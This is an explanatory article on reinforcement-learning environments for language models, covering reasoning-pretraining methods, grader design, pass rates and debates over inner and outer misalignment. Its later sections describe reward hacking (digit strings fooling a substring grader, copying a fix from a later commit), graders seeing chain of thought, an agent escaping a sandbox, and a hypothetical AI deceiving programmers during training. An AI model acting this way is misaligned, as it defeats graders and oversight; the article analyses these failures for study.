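RPT taught its model to use reasoning that had at first hurt its predictions. On the hardest positions in held-out maths text, the original model predicted 20.4% of tokens correctly without reasoning and only 1.4% with it. After RPT, it predicted 23.8% correctly with reasoning. That is about 3 percentage points better than the original model without reasoning, a small gain for responses of up to 8,192 tokens per prediction. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

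Dong and colleagues also compared RPT with ordinary next-token training on the same maths text. Before any further reinforcement learning, the original model scored 51.2% on a set of test problems, the RPT model 56.3%, and the model with ordinary training 10.7%. That last score is stronger evidence that training on plain solutions damages a reasoning model than that RPT works well. The comparison also didn't match compute. RPT used about two million attempts, over 1,000 steps with 256 prefixes per step and 8 attempts per prefix.

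Hatamizadeh and colleagues did try to match compute. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a reasoning dataset and averaged its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Training | Input tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.19% |
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 170 million | 35.01% |
| Ordinary next-token prediction, estimated equal compute | 6 billion | 38.04% |
| RLP | 170 million | 43.36% |

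RLP beats the compute-matched baseline by about 5 percentage points, but the baseline may be weak. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, never exceeded RLP's rate of one millionth, and ordinary pretraining typically uses much higher rates. With batches of 6 million tokens, the model received only about 1,000 updates in the 6-billion-token run and 28 in the shorter one. A better-tuned baseline might close part of the gap.

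Much of the early advantage also disappears after later training. For this later training, Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave all their models the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the Tencent group gave its 4-billion-parameter model reinforcement learning on maths problems.

| Comparison | Lead before later training | Lead after later training |
|---|---|---|
| RLP against ordinary training, 1.7 billion parameters | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |
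| RLP against ordinary training, 12 billion parameters | 18.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Tencent's method against instruction fine-tuning alone, on the 2024 AIME | 6.6 points | 2.3 points |

Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains compound with later training, but the leads shrink in all three comparisons. Later training evidently produces much of the same improvement as the early rewards. A lead of 2 or 3 points remains. It's more convincing for RLP than for Tencent's method, because Li and colleagues didn't include a compute-matched run of ordinary training.

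Dong and colleagues left testing RPT on a base model for future work, and the RLP experiments did this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model averaged about 34% before either kind of training. When both methods used the same maths documents, but RPT scored many positions per document and RLP only one, the model averaged 41.69% after RPT and 43.35% after RLP. In a separate experiment on other data, where both methods scored the same number of positions, the averages were 35.68% for RPT and 42.86% for RLP. RPT can therefore help a base model, but its all-or-nothing reward seems to need many more scored positions.

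A base model may already have been trained on reasoning text. The pretraining data of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 included synthetic text from several other models, among them the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP to a version of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 that had completed only a fifth of its pretraining. Its average score in mathematics rose from 21.9% to 50.1%, but its score on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, rose only from 11.6% to 13.1%. Scores so far below the 25% expected from guessing suggest that the model often failed to give a valid answer, so learning to present an answer could account for part of the gains on other tests. The same may apply to Tencent's smallest model, which rose from 16.7% to 28.3% on GPQA, which also has four options per question.

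BOW's experiments started from instruction-tuned models, which already know how to answer test questions. These are the averages over ten reasoning benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.7% | 67.1% |
| RPT-style reward | 66.4% | 61.5% |
| RLP-style reward | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| BOW | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| BOW with penalty | 70.8% | 67.4% |

No method improved on the original model by much more than 1 point, and the RPT-style reward clearly lowered scores. Shen and colleagues built their own versions of the rival methods and trained them on stories, so the table is weak evidence against the methods as first published. The runs also used different amounts of compute. On the Qwen model, the RPT-style run took about 24 GPU-hours, BOW took 36, and BOW with the penalty took 48.

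### Text that teaches nothing

When all the attempts to continue a prefix earn the same reward, none is better than the group's average, so the model doesn't change. This happens with easy tokens, such as "of" after "The capital", and with tokens that no reasoning could predict, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number.

RPT uses a small model to find positions where the next token is uncertain, so that it doesn't waste attempts on easy tokens. This filter still keeps phone numbers, whose digits are very hard to predict. BOW uses GPT-4.1 mini to select positions where the next word requires reasoning. With random selection instead, its average score fell by 0.3 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. RLP chooses one position per document at random and still improved its base model using research papers, textbooks and web material. However, the web material consisted of question-and-answer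 pairs, which are closer to the benchmarks than most web pages are.

The choice of reward also matters when the true token is unlikely. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of predicting it, all eight attempts fail 99.2% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from that token under RPT. A logarithmic reward is still 0.69 higher for reasoning that raises the token's probability to 0.2% than for reasoning that leaves it at 0.1%. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about fine-tuning on questions and answers. A reward equal to the probability of the reference answer produces no learning when that probability starts near zero, and a log-probability reward avoids the problem.

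Even so, RLP is a poor way to learn new facts. Cross-entropy training directly raises the probability of the recorded token, whereas RLP uses that token only to compute the reward for the reasoning. Adjusting the prediction itself would add a second term to the gradient, equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the true text after the reasoning. RLP leaves this term out, so it mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. It also takes a lot of compute. With 16 attempts of up to 2,048 tokens each, the model may write 32,768 tokens to get feedback on a single token of the corpus, whereas ordinary pretraining provides feedback on every token.

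### Turning documents into questions

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls the rewards in this family pseudo-rewards, because raw text offers no objective verification. The match between a prediction and the text can be checked objectively, but it doesn't show that the text is true or well argued. If a page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the model is rewarded for reasoning that leads to "Sydney".

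In another approach, a language model reads the document and writes a question whose answer a grader can check, and the model in training sees only the question. *Webscale-RL* (2025) does this, as does *ARES* (2026), which produces a question that makes sense without the document, a reference answer, and a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). From the sentence about Canberra, it might produce "Is Australia's capital on the coast?" The rubric could give most of the weight to the answer "no" and some to naming Canberra, so that a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

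*Golden Goose* (2026) converts internet text that is rich in reasoning but hard to verify into tasks with checkable answers. The paper compares further training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an existing collection of tasks with further training on a mixture of those tasks and the new ones. On some benchmarks, the model got worse with the existing tasks alone but improved with the mixture. On others, it improved faster with the mixture, or the two runs gave similar results.

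Conversion changes the environment more than RPT or RLP does. In those methods, the corpus supplies both the situations and the answers, so how often a kind of passage appears in it still affects what the model learns. After conversion, the situations are questions written by a language model, and the document serves only as the answer key, like the atlas in the quiz example. Details that no question covers don't affect the reward. This can be an advantage, since there is little use in having a model use thousands of tokens to predict whether the next word is "inland" or "between". But mistakes in the document can still end up in the answer key, and the model that writes the questions can add its own. If a question is about a fact that the model being trained has never learned, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the reward.

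## What does a working environment for a language model contain?

A question with an answer key, like those that language models now write from documents, needs software around it before a model can train on it. This software must give the model the question, carry out its actions, decide when the attempt is over and compute the reward. The harness is the program that gives the model its prompt and tools, runs its actions and returns the results. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first situation to the last.

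The people who build this software disagree about which parts make up the environment. Barber and Denain treat the prompt and the grader as parts of the task. They define the environment as the actions open to the model plus the surrounding context that determines their effects, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. They add that some people use "environment" for a single container with one task, and others for a collection of containers with many tasks.

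In *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Will Brown gives two definitions of an environment a few minutes apart. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, a company that makes training tools. In his first definition, the agent is a model plus a harness, and the environment is a task, a world (such as a code base or a set of browser tabs) and a scoring rule. In the second, an environment is "tasks, harness, and rewards", which moves the harness from the agent to the environment.

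Prime Intellect has defined an environment in three ways for verifiers, its library for building them. Prime Intellect's *Overview* gives the first two definitions. In the now-deprecated version, an environment contains a dataset, a harness and a reward function. In the newer version, it combines a harness with a "taskset", in which each task carries its own rewards. A later revision, described in Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub*, defines the environment as the control flow between agents, meaning how many of them work on a task, in what order, and how to judge the finished set. PyTorch's *LLM Interface*, the guide to the TorchRL library, uses "environment" for the layer that loads data, runs tools, computes rewards and formats text.

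These descriptions all refer to much the same software. A working system needs starting situations, permitted actions, a program that carries out the actions, a stopping rule and a grader, regardless of which of these parts are called the "environment".

### A file of maths questions

Prime Intellect's *Environments* starts from a file with two rows, "What is 2+2?" with the answer "4" and "What is 3*5?" with the answer "15". Turning such a file into an environment takes five decisions:

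1. The prompt template turns each question into the text that the model receives. It might add an instruction to work through the problem and put the final answer in a box.
2. The answer parser finds the final answer in the response, here by reading whatever is in the box.
3. The comparison rule decides whether that answer matches the key.
4. The length limit stops the response after, say, 2,000 tokens.
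5. The reward turns the result into a number. The simplest choice is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, including a response that hits the limit before it reaches an answer.

Prime Intellect's documentation contains three different rules for comparing a response with the key. A sample program in the overview gives the reward only if the whole response equals the key. A sample in the guide to environments gives it if the key occurs anywhere in the response. The library also has a ready-made maths grader that reads a boxed answer and tests whether it is mathematically equivalent to the key. The table shows how these three kinds of rule would score four responses to "What is 3*5?", if the third requires a boxed answer.

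| Response | Whole response equals "15" | "15" occurs in the response | Value in the box equals 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, with no box | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 × 5 = 15, with the 15 in a box | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30/2 in a box | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 115 in a box | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The questions and the answer key are the same in all three columns. Under the first rule, a model that shows its working always gets 0, so training would teach it to answer without showing its working. Under the second rule, a wrong answer can get full marks.

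Designers often add up several rewards with different weights. One of Prime Intellect's examples gives a weight of 1 to the share of required keywords that appear in the response and 0.1 to a brevity score. The brevity score is 1 for responses under 500 characters and 0.5 for longer ones. A long response with every keyword scores 1.05, and a short one with none scores 0.1. If the weight on brevity were above 2, the short response would score higher.

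The length limit also affects what the model learns. Fiorucci (2026) warns in *Let LLMs Wander* that a model already trained to reason may write so much that a tight limit cuts off many of its early responses. Cutting them off wastes compute and can damage useful behaviour, because the model gets a low score for reasoning that might have led to the right answer.

In verifiers, a one-step environment like this uses the general program for multi-turn conversations, with the number of turns set to one and no reply from the environment.

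### A repository with failing tests

Barber and Denain's first example of an environment is a code repository with a bug. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a programmer wrote the condition as "more than 50", so one test, for an order of exactly $50, fails.

The starting situation is a prompt describing the problem and a container holding an operating system and the repository at a particular commit (a saved version of the code). The model's actions are commands to read files, edit them and run programs. The model first runs the tests, and the harness adds the error message to the conversation. The model then opens the file, changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", and runs the tests again, and they all pass.

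If the model had instead changed "more than 50" to "more than 49", the failing test would also pass. But an order of $49.50 would then get free delivery, and a test that used to pass might fail. Unlike the maths file, this environment is interactive, because the model's edit changes the files, and the files determine what the next command returns.

The conversation is also only part of the state here, whereas in the token-level process for plain text, the text so far was the whole state. A model could run the same ten commands in two repositories and see the same output, then get different test results because the repositories differ in a file it hasn't opened.

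The harness keeps some parts of the environment out of the model's control. In Prime Intellect's sandbox example, the tool that runs code needs the code and a session number. The model supplies only the code, and the environment fills in the session number so that each rollout's commands go to its own session. In the library's standard tool environment, the rollout ends when the model replies without calling a tool or reaches the turn limit.

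The grader then runs the tests that failed before and should now pass, and the tests that passed before and should still pass. Passing them all doesn't guarantee good code. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions probably pass the tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs, which the tests don't measure.

Such tasks can come from work that programmers have already finished. Brown recommends taking a real code change, with its description and tests, removing parts of it, and asking the model to restore them. Because the designer starts from the solution, the designer knows that a successful end state exists. Questions written from documents work the same way if the model in training has to find the right passage by itself.

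### How much a given model can learn

A particular model may learn nothing from an environment that works perfectly. Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, like RLP, compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and one rollout in 64 succeeds, the average is about 0.016, so the success is 0.984 above it and each failure is 0.016 below. As with prefixes of pretraining text, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout earns the same reward, because no reward differs from the average.

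A model with a pass rate of p fails all n independent rollouts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a pass rate of 2%, every rollout in a group of 64 fails with probability 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, and the model learns nothing from those groups. The table gives the share of groups in which all the rollouts have the same score.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
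| 2% | 85% | 27% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 6% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The figures are the same for pass rates of 70% and 30%, and for 98% and 2%, because a group in which every attempt succeeds is no more useful than one in which every attempt fails.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task the model never passes may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model becomes able to solve some of the 0% tasks as it improves. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A badly chosen task wastes money. Interviewees said writing one costs $200 to $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends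 about $2,400 on compute for each task during training.

Designers can also adjust the environment to the model. Fiorucci taught noughts and crosses to LFM2-2.6B, a small open model that sometimes beat a random opponent but rarely drew against a perfect one. It would have had almost no wins to learn from against a perfect opponent, so in the first round of training the opponent moved at random 20 to 70% of the time. After that round, the model drew 85 of 100 games against perfect play, where a draw is the best possible result. Fiorucci then lowered the share of random moves to between 0 and 25%. He kept some randomness because training only against perfect opponents had made the model too defensive to exploit mistakes.

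An opponent makes the transitions random, unlike those in plain text generation, and this randomness can mislead a method that compares rollouts. If one rollout meets a careless opponent and the next a perfect one, the difference in reward is a poor measure of the model's moves. Fiorucci gave every rollout in a group an opponent of the same strength and fixed the random numbers so that the same position always drew the same reply within the group. Training collapsed when the model updated on fewer than 256 games at a time, which he attributes to too narrow a range of games and opponents in each update.

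### Where the environment ends

Sutton and Barto count everything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment. Their definition puts the harness in the environment during reinforcement learning, because training changes only the model's parameters. Brown's other definition, which puts the harness in the agent, suits a company that redesigns the harness and retrains the model to improve them as a pair.

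When a language model uses a tool, the model writes a command, software in the environment computes the result, and both go into one conversation. TorchRL keeps a mask that marks which tokens the model generated, so that the policy gradient applies only to those tokens and not to ones the model never chose. Brown describes a method called ECHO that also adds a supervised loss on the text the environment returns, so that the model learns what to expect from its commands. ECHO applies next-token prediction to the consequences of the model's own actions, which Sutton found missing from pretraining.

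Sometimes the designer has to imitate the outside world. Prime Intellect builds simulated versions of tools and web applications whose real back ends it can't control, and draws on records of real use to make them more faithful. A designer can plant the answer in a simulator, which makes the task easy to grade, but the model may also learn the simulator's errors.

A separate reward model is part of the environment by Sutton and Barto's test, as long as training the policy doesn't change it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) instead treat one language model as the policy, transition function and reward function in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*. The token-level formulation already makes the model a policy that can simulate its own episodes. The paper's contribution is to define the reward for an action as the logarithm of the probability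 the model gives it, ln π(a).

In their method, the model writes two responses, A and B, and a person picks the better one. The model's own probabilities serve as a forecast of the choice:

probability that the person prefers A = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B))

Training brings this forecast closer to what people choose. Xu and colleagues tested the method on one prompt with two possible responses, −1 and 1. The pretrained model gave −1 a probability of 0.77, while the target population preferred it two thirds of the time. When the two sampled responses differ, the forecast for −1 equals the probability the model gives −1, so the loss is lowest when that probability is two thirds. The trained model matched this proportion. Ordinary reinforcement learning moved the model towards answering −1 every time, and adding a strong penalty for departing from the pretrained model only kept the probability near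 0.77.

The separation survives in one place, because the people's choices still come from outside, and they carry all the new information. Suppose instead that the model received ln π(a) as the reward for its own responses and nobody judged them. Its expected reward would be

π(−1) ln π(−1) + π(1) ln π(1)

This is −0.54 at the pretrained probabilities and rises to its maximum of 0 when one response has all the probability, so the model would learn to repeat its most probable response. The model can't supply the transitions for a repository either, because the container determines whether the tests pass and the model can only predict the result.

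The model's own reasoning is part of the policy's output because the model generates every word of it, although each word then becomes part of the next situation. It is harder to decide whether the grader should receive the reasoning. A grader that checks only the final answer still affects the reasoning, because training makes any reasoning that precedes a success more likely. A grader that scores the reasoning directly pushes the model toward writing whatever scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people who read it to check whether the model is cheating.

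OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. One, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's own training has not always followed this recommendation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a post in which OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored chains of thought in some training of recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

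A grader that doesn't see the model's reasoning can still examine the commands the model ran and the files it changed, as well as the final answer. For tasks with tools, Brown suggests comparing the final state of a database with the expected one.

Agents' actions can also reach beyond the intended environment, as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models.

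### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

A designer writes a grader with certain rollouts in mind, but the grader scores every rollout, including those nobody foresaw. Reward hacking happens when training finds an unforeseen rollout that scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

Prime Intellect's sample rule that checks whether the key appears anywhere in the response is easy to exploit. A response that lists the digits from 0 to 9 earns the reward on every question with a one-digit answer. A string of 1,002 digits can contain every combination of three digits. A model that always wrote this string would score 100% on any file whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000, without using the questions. During training, a model is more likely to learn a milder version first. For example, if it gives 15 a 60% chance of being right and 25 a 40% chance, it can raise its expected reward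 from 0.6 to 1 by naming both.

The model may find a later commit in the repository that already contains the fix and copy it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave this as a reason for designers to set up the code carefully. Such exploits can spread quickly during training. Suppose a model tries to repair the bug in 95% of its rollouts and succeeds in a fifth of those. In the other 5%, it copies the fix, which always passes the tests. If the model trains only on its successes, each round multiplies the odds of copying by five. The share of rollouts that copy rises from 5% to 21%, then 57%, then 87%. The same process spread long answers in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, but there the long answers were the better method.

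Fiorucci found a flaw in his environment's transitions, even though the grader scored every game correctly. An early version of his perfect opponent always took the first free square when several moves were equally good. The trained model got excellent scores but played badly against Fiorucci, because it had memorised how that one opponent played. When the model moves first and the opponent's replies never vary, at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 945 games are possible, out of 255,168 in all. The reward was therefore counting wins in a much smaller game than the one he meant to teach.

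Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A grader rarely works the first time, and one founder described "many many iterations". Brown finds that telling a model not to cheat doesn't reliably stop it during a rollout, but a language model acting as judge often recognises the cheating afterwards. He also recommends short trial runs, because some exploits appear only once training begins. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines call for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test.

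A judge of this kind is itself a grader, so it too has cases that nobody foresaw. It helps most with exploits that a person would recognise at a glance. Fiorucci's problem was harder to spot because each winning game looked like good play. A model that learns to exploit one grader can also behave worse in unrelated situations.

### From rollouts back to a dataset

Developers can also save the rollouts as training text. Barber and Denain report that successful rollouts serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning. This method needs only one good rollout per task, whereas reinforcement learning needs several with different scores. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore practical when good rollouts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer it because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to set up.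 Sellers often can't tell which method their customers use.

Fiorucci did both. Before any reinforcement learning, he had GPT-5 Mini, a larger OpenAI model, play 200 example games in his environment, removed the games it lost, and fine-tuned LFM2-2.6B on the rest. LFM2-2.6B then followed the required format almost perfectly and made fewer illegal moves, but its strategy was still weak. After reinforcement learning in the same environment, it outperformed GPT-5 Mini against a perfect opponent and did about as well as GPT-5 Mini against opponents that moved at random.

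The saved games are a corpus again. The reward determines only which games are kept, much like the filter in Qin and Springenberg's argument. The file records transitions only for the moves that GPT-5 Mini made, so it contains no reply to any other move. Because the filter keeps or discards whole games, a poor opening stays in the training text whenever the opponent failed to punish it, and the next-token loss trains the model to copy that opening along with the good moves.

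## What score applies to situations that training never included?

A corpus has no continuation for a prompt that doesn't appear in it, just as the saved games contain no reply to a move that GPT-5 Mini didn't make. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion about GPT-3's base objective raised this problem by asking how anyone could tell that GPT-3 was doing worse on a new prompt than it had in training.

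*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "base objective" for the criterion by which training selects one possible system over another. The selected system may pursue an objective of its own, which the paper calls a mesa-objective. If the two objectives agree throughout training but differ later, the system scores well in training and behaves badly elsewhere, a problem called inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means that the base objective itself favours something people don't want.

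To find inner misalignment in GPT-3, a researcher would have to score it by the base objective on prompts outside the training data. The four candidates from the opening post differ in whether such a score exists:

| Candidate objective | Score on a prompt outside the dataset |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | exists if the prompt has a true next word |
| Predict it as if the text were typical of the internet in 2019 | depends on how such text would usually continue |
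| Predict it for a weighted random sample from the dataset | none |
| Predict it for the parts GPT-3 saw, with corrected weights | none |

Suppose two models match the quiz file's frequencies exactly, so they have the same average loss on it. After "Capital of New Zealand?", which isn't in the file, one gives "Wellington" a probability of 0.9 and "Auckland" 0.1, and the other does the reverse. If the file had contained this question with the answer "Wellington", their losses on the answer would have been 0.11 and 2.30 nats. With the answer "Auckland", the losses would have been reversed. The cross-entropy formula works for any prompt that has a next token to score, but the file doesn't provide one for this question.

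The opening post pointed out that if the base objective is defined only on the dataset, GPT-3 can't do badly by it anywhere else, so inner misalignment is impossible by definition. Expected return, the usual base objective in reinforcement learning, raises the same problem once a model is in use and its parameters are fixed, because nobody is computing rewards for it then.

### Three answers about GPT-3

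One respondent accepted that the score is undefined and saw no problem with that. For text outside the training data, there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received, only a counterfactual question about what signal it would have received if the text had been included. The same respondent dismissed the difference between the last two candidates, because "the training data" normally means the text a model was actually trained on. The questioner agreed that this difference was only a matter of wording.

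This is correct as history, but the answer to the counterfactual question depends on who would have written the missing text. Whichever of the two models scored better on a geographer's line about New Zealand would score worse on a careless writer's line.

Janus's essay "Simulators" suggests a way to choose a score for situations outside training. The version published by Conjecture, an AI alignment company, describes the outer objective of predictive training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". On one reading, the corpus is a sample from some source, and the right prediction for a new prompt is the continuation that source would most likely produce.

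However, the quiz file isn't enough to identify its source. Its writers might name the capital 70% of the time and the country's largest city otherwise, or they might know every capital except Australia's, which they get wrong 30% of the time. Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France, so the two sources give the file the same probability. For New Zealand, the first source answers "Wellington" with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 1. Someone who thinks the sources equally likely should predict "Wellington" with probability 0.85, and someone who gives the second source a 90% chance should predict it with probability 0.97. Nothing in the file supports one figure over the other. A larger corpus rules out more sources, but the remaining ones can still differ on a sufficiently unusual prompt.

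The person who replied that the whole question was wrong asked instead for GPT-3's "training story", Evan Hubinger's term for an account of what kind of model the developers want and why they expect training to produce it. This person argued that most optimism about language models depends on the models generalising in better ways than pursuing low prediction error. A developer who wants a helpful assistant doesn't care whether it minimises cross-entropy on a customer's next message. Even if the model won't simply learn to minimise cross-entropy, the developer can't tell from that whether training has failed.

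The questioner worried that training stories would make self-deception easier. A philosopher can point out where an explicit objective departs from human values, whereas a developer with a training story can claim that the model does what they meant. The questioner suggested keeping the old terms and listing several reasonable versions of the base objective. A model that fits none of them is misaligned whichever version is used. Anyone who expects a model to pursue "the training objective" would also have to explain why it would learn one version and not another.

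### CoinRun and rewards from a program

Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, describes what can happen when a policy that earned high rewards in training moves to a new environment without further training:

- It behaves incompetently, which is a failure of its capabilities to generalise.
- It behaves competently and as people want, which is aligned behaviour.
- It behaves competently but badly, and the original reward function would give it a high reward. This is outer misalignment, or reward misspecification.
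- It behaves competently but badly, and the original reward function would give it a low reward. This is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation.

The last two differ only in the reward that the original function would give in the new environment. In a video game, a program can usually compute that reward. CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

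The training rewards fit two different rules, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". With the reward written as 1 for success, a coin away from the agent's usual route separates them:

| Behaviour | Training levels, either rule | Moved coin, "reach the coin" | Moved coin, "reach the end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs to the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The game's code contains the rule about the coin, so it can return a reward for any position of the agent and the coin, including positions that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore agree that running past the coin is goal misgeneralisation. A corpus has no program that can score continuations of a new prompt. Even a long prefix that does occur in the corpus usually has only one recorded continuation.

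Ngo warns that his classification becomes unclear when the new environment is very different from the training environment. A reward function for Go against a computer carries over easily to Go against a person. But when a policy moves from a simulation to the real world, or from one task to another, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even when people are the judges.

### Rewards from people

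Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a quiz about this to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In one scenario, an AI system writes pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). Programmers check each one, merge it if it is useful, and reward the system. The programmers never make a mistake in training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to merge changes that add useless print statements all day.

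Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In a second scenario, Shah added that the system had realised it was in training and had written useful code to trick the programmers. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But the second scenario only adds detail to the first, so someone who is sure that the second is inner misalignment can't also be sure that the first is outer.

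Shah traces the difficulty to the missing rewards. If the objective was "how useful the change is, as a programmer judges it", the useless print statements score badly and the failure is inner. If it was "the probability that a programmer merges the change", they score well and the failure is outer. Both objectives fit every reward given in training. Choosing between them requires deciding what reward the programmers "would have" given in a situation that training never included, and whether to imagine them at their desks or on the farm.

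A commenter replied that this reward is often available, since researchers can run the reward function or ask the people who gave the ratings. The commenter objected instead that a reward in a situation outside training had no influence on the final model, so its value can't explain why the model failed. Shah agreed that this was another reason to distrust the classification.

A hypothetical score is still useful, even though the commenter is right about causes. In the comments on Alex Turner's *Four Usages of Loss in AI*, one reader argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, will correct behaviour with a high loss given enough time. If bad behaviour would score badly in a situation that training left out, developers can add that situation and expect an improvement, provided that the behaviour doesn't cause a catastrophe first. If the behaviour would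 score well, more training of the same kind makes it worse. The reader also sees some reason to expect that a policy with low losses across many training environments will have low losses in others.

Shah considered classifying misalignment only by whether the feedback in training was good, without using rewards outside training. If "good" means that useful code earned a reward and useless code didn't, the feedback was good and both scenarios are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding useful code only when the system wrote it for the right reasons, the second scenario becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded a trick. The first is then ambiguous, since its description doesn't include the system's reasons. This version also needs some counterfactual rewards, for code the system could have written in training but didn't.

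### Classifying failures by their cause

Ngo instead asks what caused the bad behaviour. If there is no further training in the new environment, the answer depends on the rewards in training and on the learner's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to generalise in one way when several fit the data. It then doesn't depend on how anyone would score the new environment. Failures caused mainly by wrong rewards are outer misalignment, and those caused mainly by inductive biases are inner misalignment. Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the behaviour. If correcting a few would be enough, the failure is clearly outer.

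By this test, CoinRun is again a case of inner misalignment, because every reward in training was correct. But the choice of levels also contributed. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed the coin less often when it was placed randomly in a small share of the training levels. This remedy changes only the situations, not the reward rule or the learner.

John Wentworth's 2020 post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* claims instead that a failure to generalise from training to deployment is always an outer alignment failure if the optimiser does its job. Its example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. The post classifies birth control as an outer failure and masturbation as an inner one. Reliable contraceptives didn't exist in the environments where humans mostly evolved, so selection couldn't act on how people used them.

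The two views differ on whether the choice of training situations belongs to the objective or to the learner's side. Chris Leong, in *On the Confusion Between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, recommends stating which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. His example is a system that must not kidnap people. It seems reasonable for the reward function to cover kidnapping if the system has general intelligence, but people feel that the training process should teach a narrow system this restriction without a special rule or examples.

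*My Preferred Framings for Reward Misspecification and Goal Misgeneralisation* builds on Ngo and Shah and looks for root causes, because the usual categories can't describe a failure with several gaps. Shah doubts that most failures have a single root cause, and Ngo calls his own classification rough because rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does. For a language model, it is more practical to name the missing situation or the wrong score directly, because each has its own remedy.

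### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner thinks that part of the confusion comes from the word "loss", which people use for four different things:

1. the computations that a machine actually carries out during training;
2. the mathematical function that those computations implement;
3. a loss that supposedly "represents" a goal, such as writing good novels;
4. something that a trained agent might itself want to minimise.

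Turner would keep the first two meanings and drop the third. If someone says a loss is "aligned with" writing good novels, he can't tell what to expect. It might mean that an agent gets a low loss only if it has really written a good novel. It might mean that, in some idealised version of the problem, only the text of good novels has a low loss. Or it might mean that training with this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels. Only the last of these claims is about what the model will do on a new prompt.

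The fourth meaning is ambiguous too. An agent that wants a low loss might want the computer to store a small number as the loss, or it might want its predictions to match future text. Either agent would do well on a corpus, but the first could also succeed by tampering with the computer. The commenter who defended hypothetical scores adds that, in imitation learning, gradient descent doesn't favour policies that act on the world to change how the loss is computed. The physical computation matters more when the score comes from taking an action and measuring the result. Next-token prediction on a fixed corpus therefore avoids one problem that an interactive environment can have.

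In the same comments, a reader defends the outer and inner categories for rewards that depend only on external behaviour, arguing that either the system did something wrong and got a reward anyway, or it did the right thing for the wrong reason. Turner answers that people could say "bad action rewarded" in the first case, and in the second say that training reinforced unwanted thinking behind a good action. His terms describe events in training, so using them doesn't require a score for anything that happened later.

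Turner later argued against the whole plan of perfecting a loss and then getting the AI to care only about it. He claimed that each step contains a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption, according to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

### Does a reward model fill the gap?

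A reward model gives a score to any response to any prompt. Formally, then, even situations that training never included have scores. For example, the response "Auckland" to the prompt "Capital of New Zealand?" has a score even if nobody has ever judged it. Unlike a hypothetical score, this one can also influence the policy, since developers can use it in training on new prompts.

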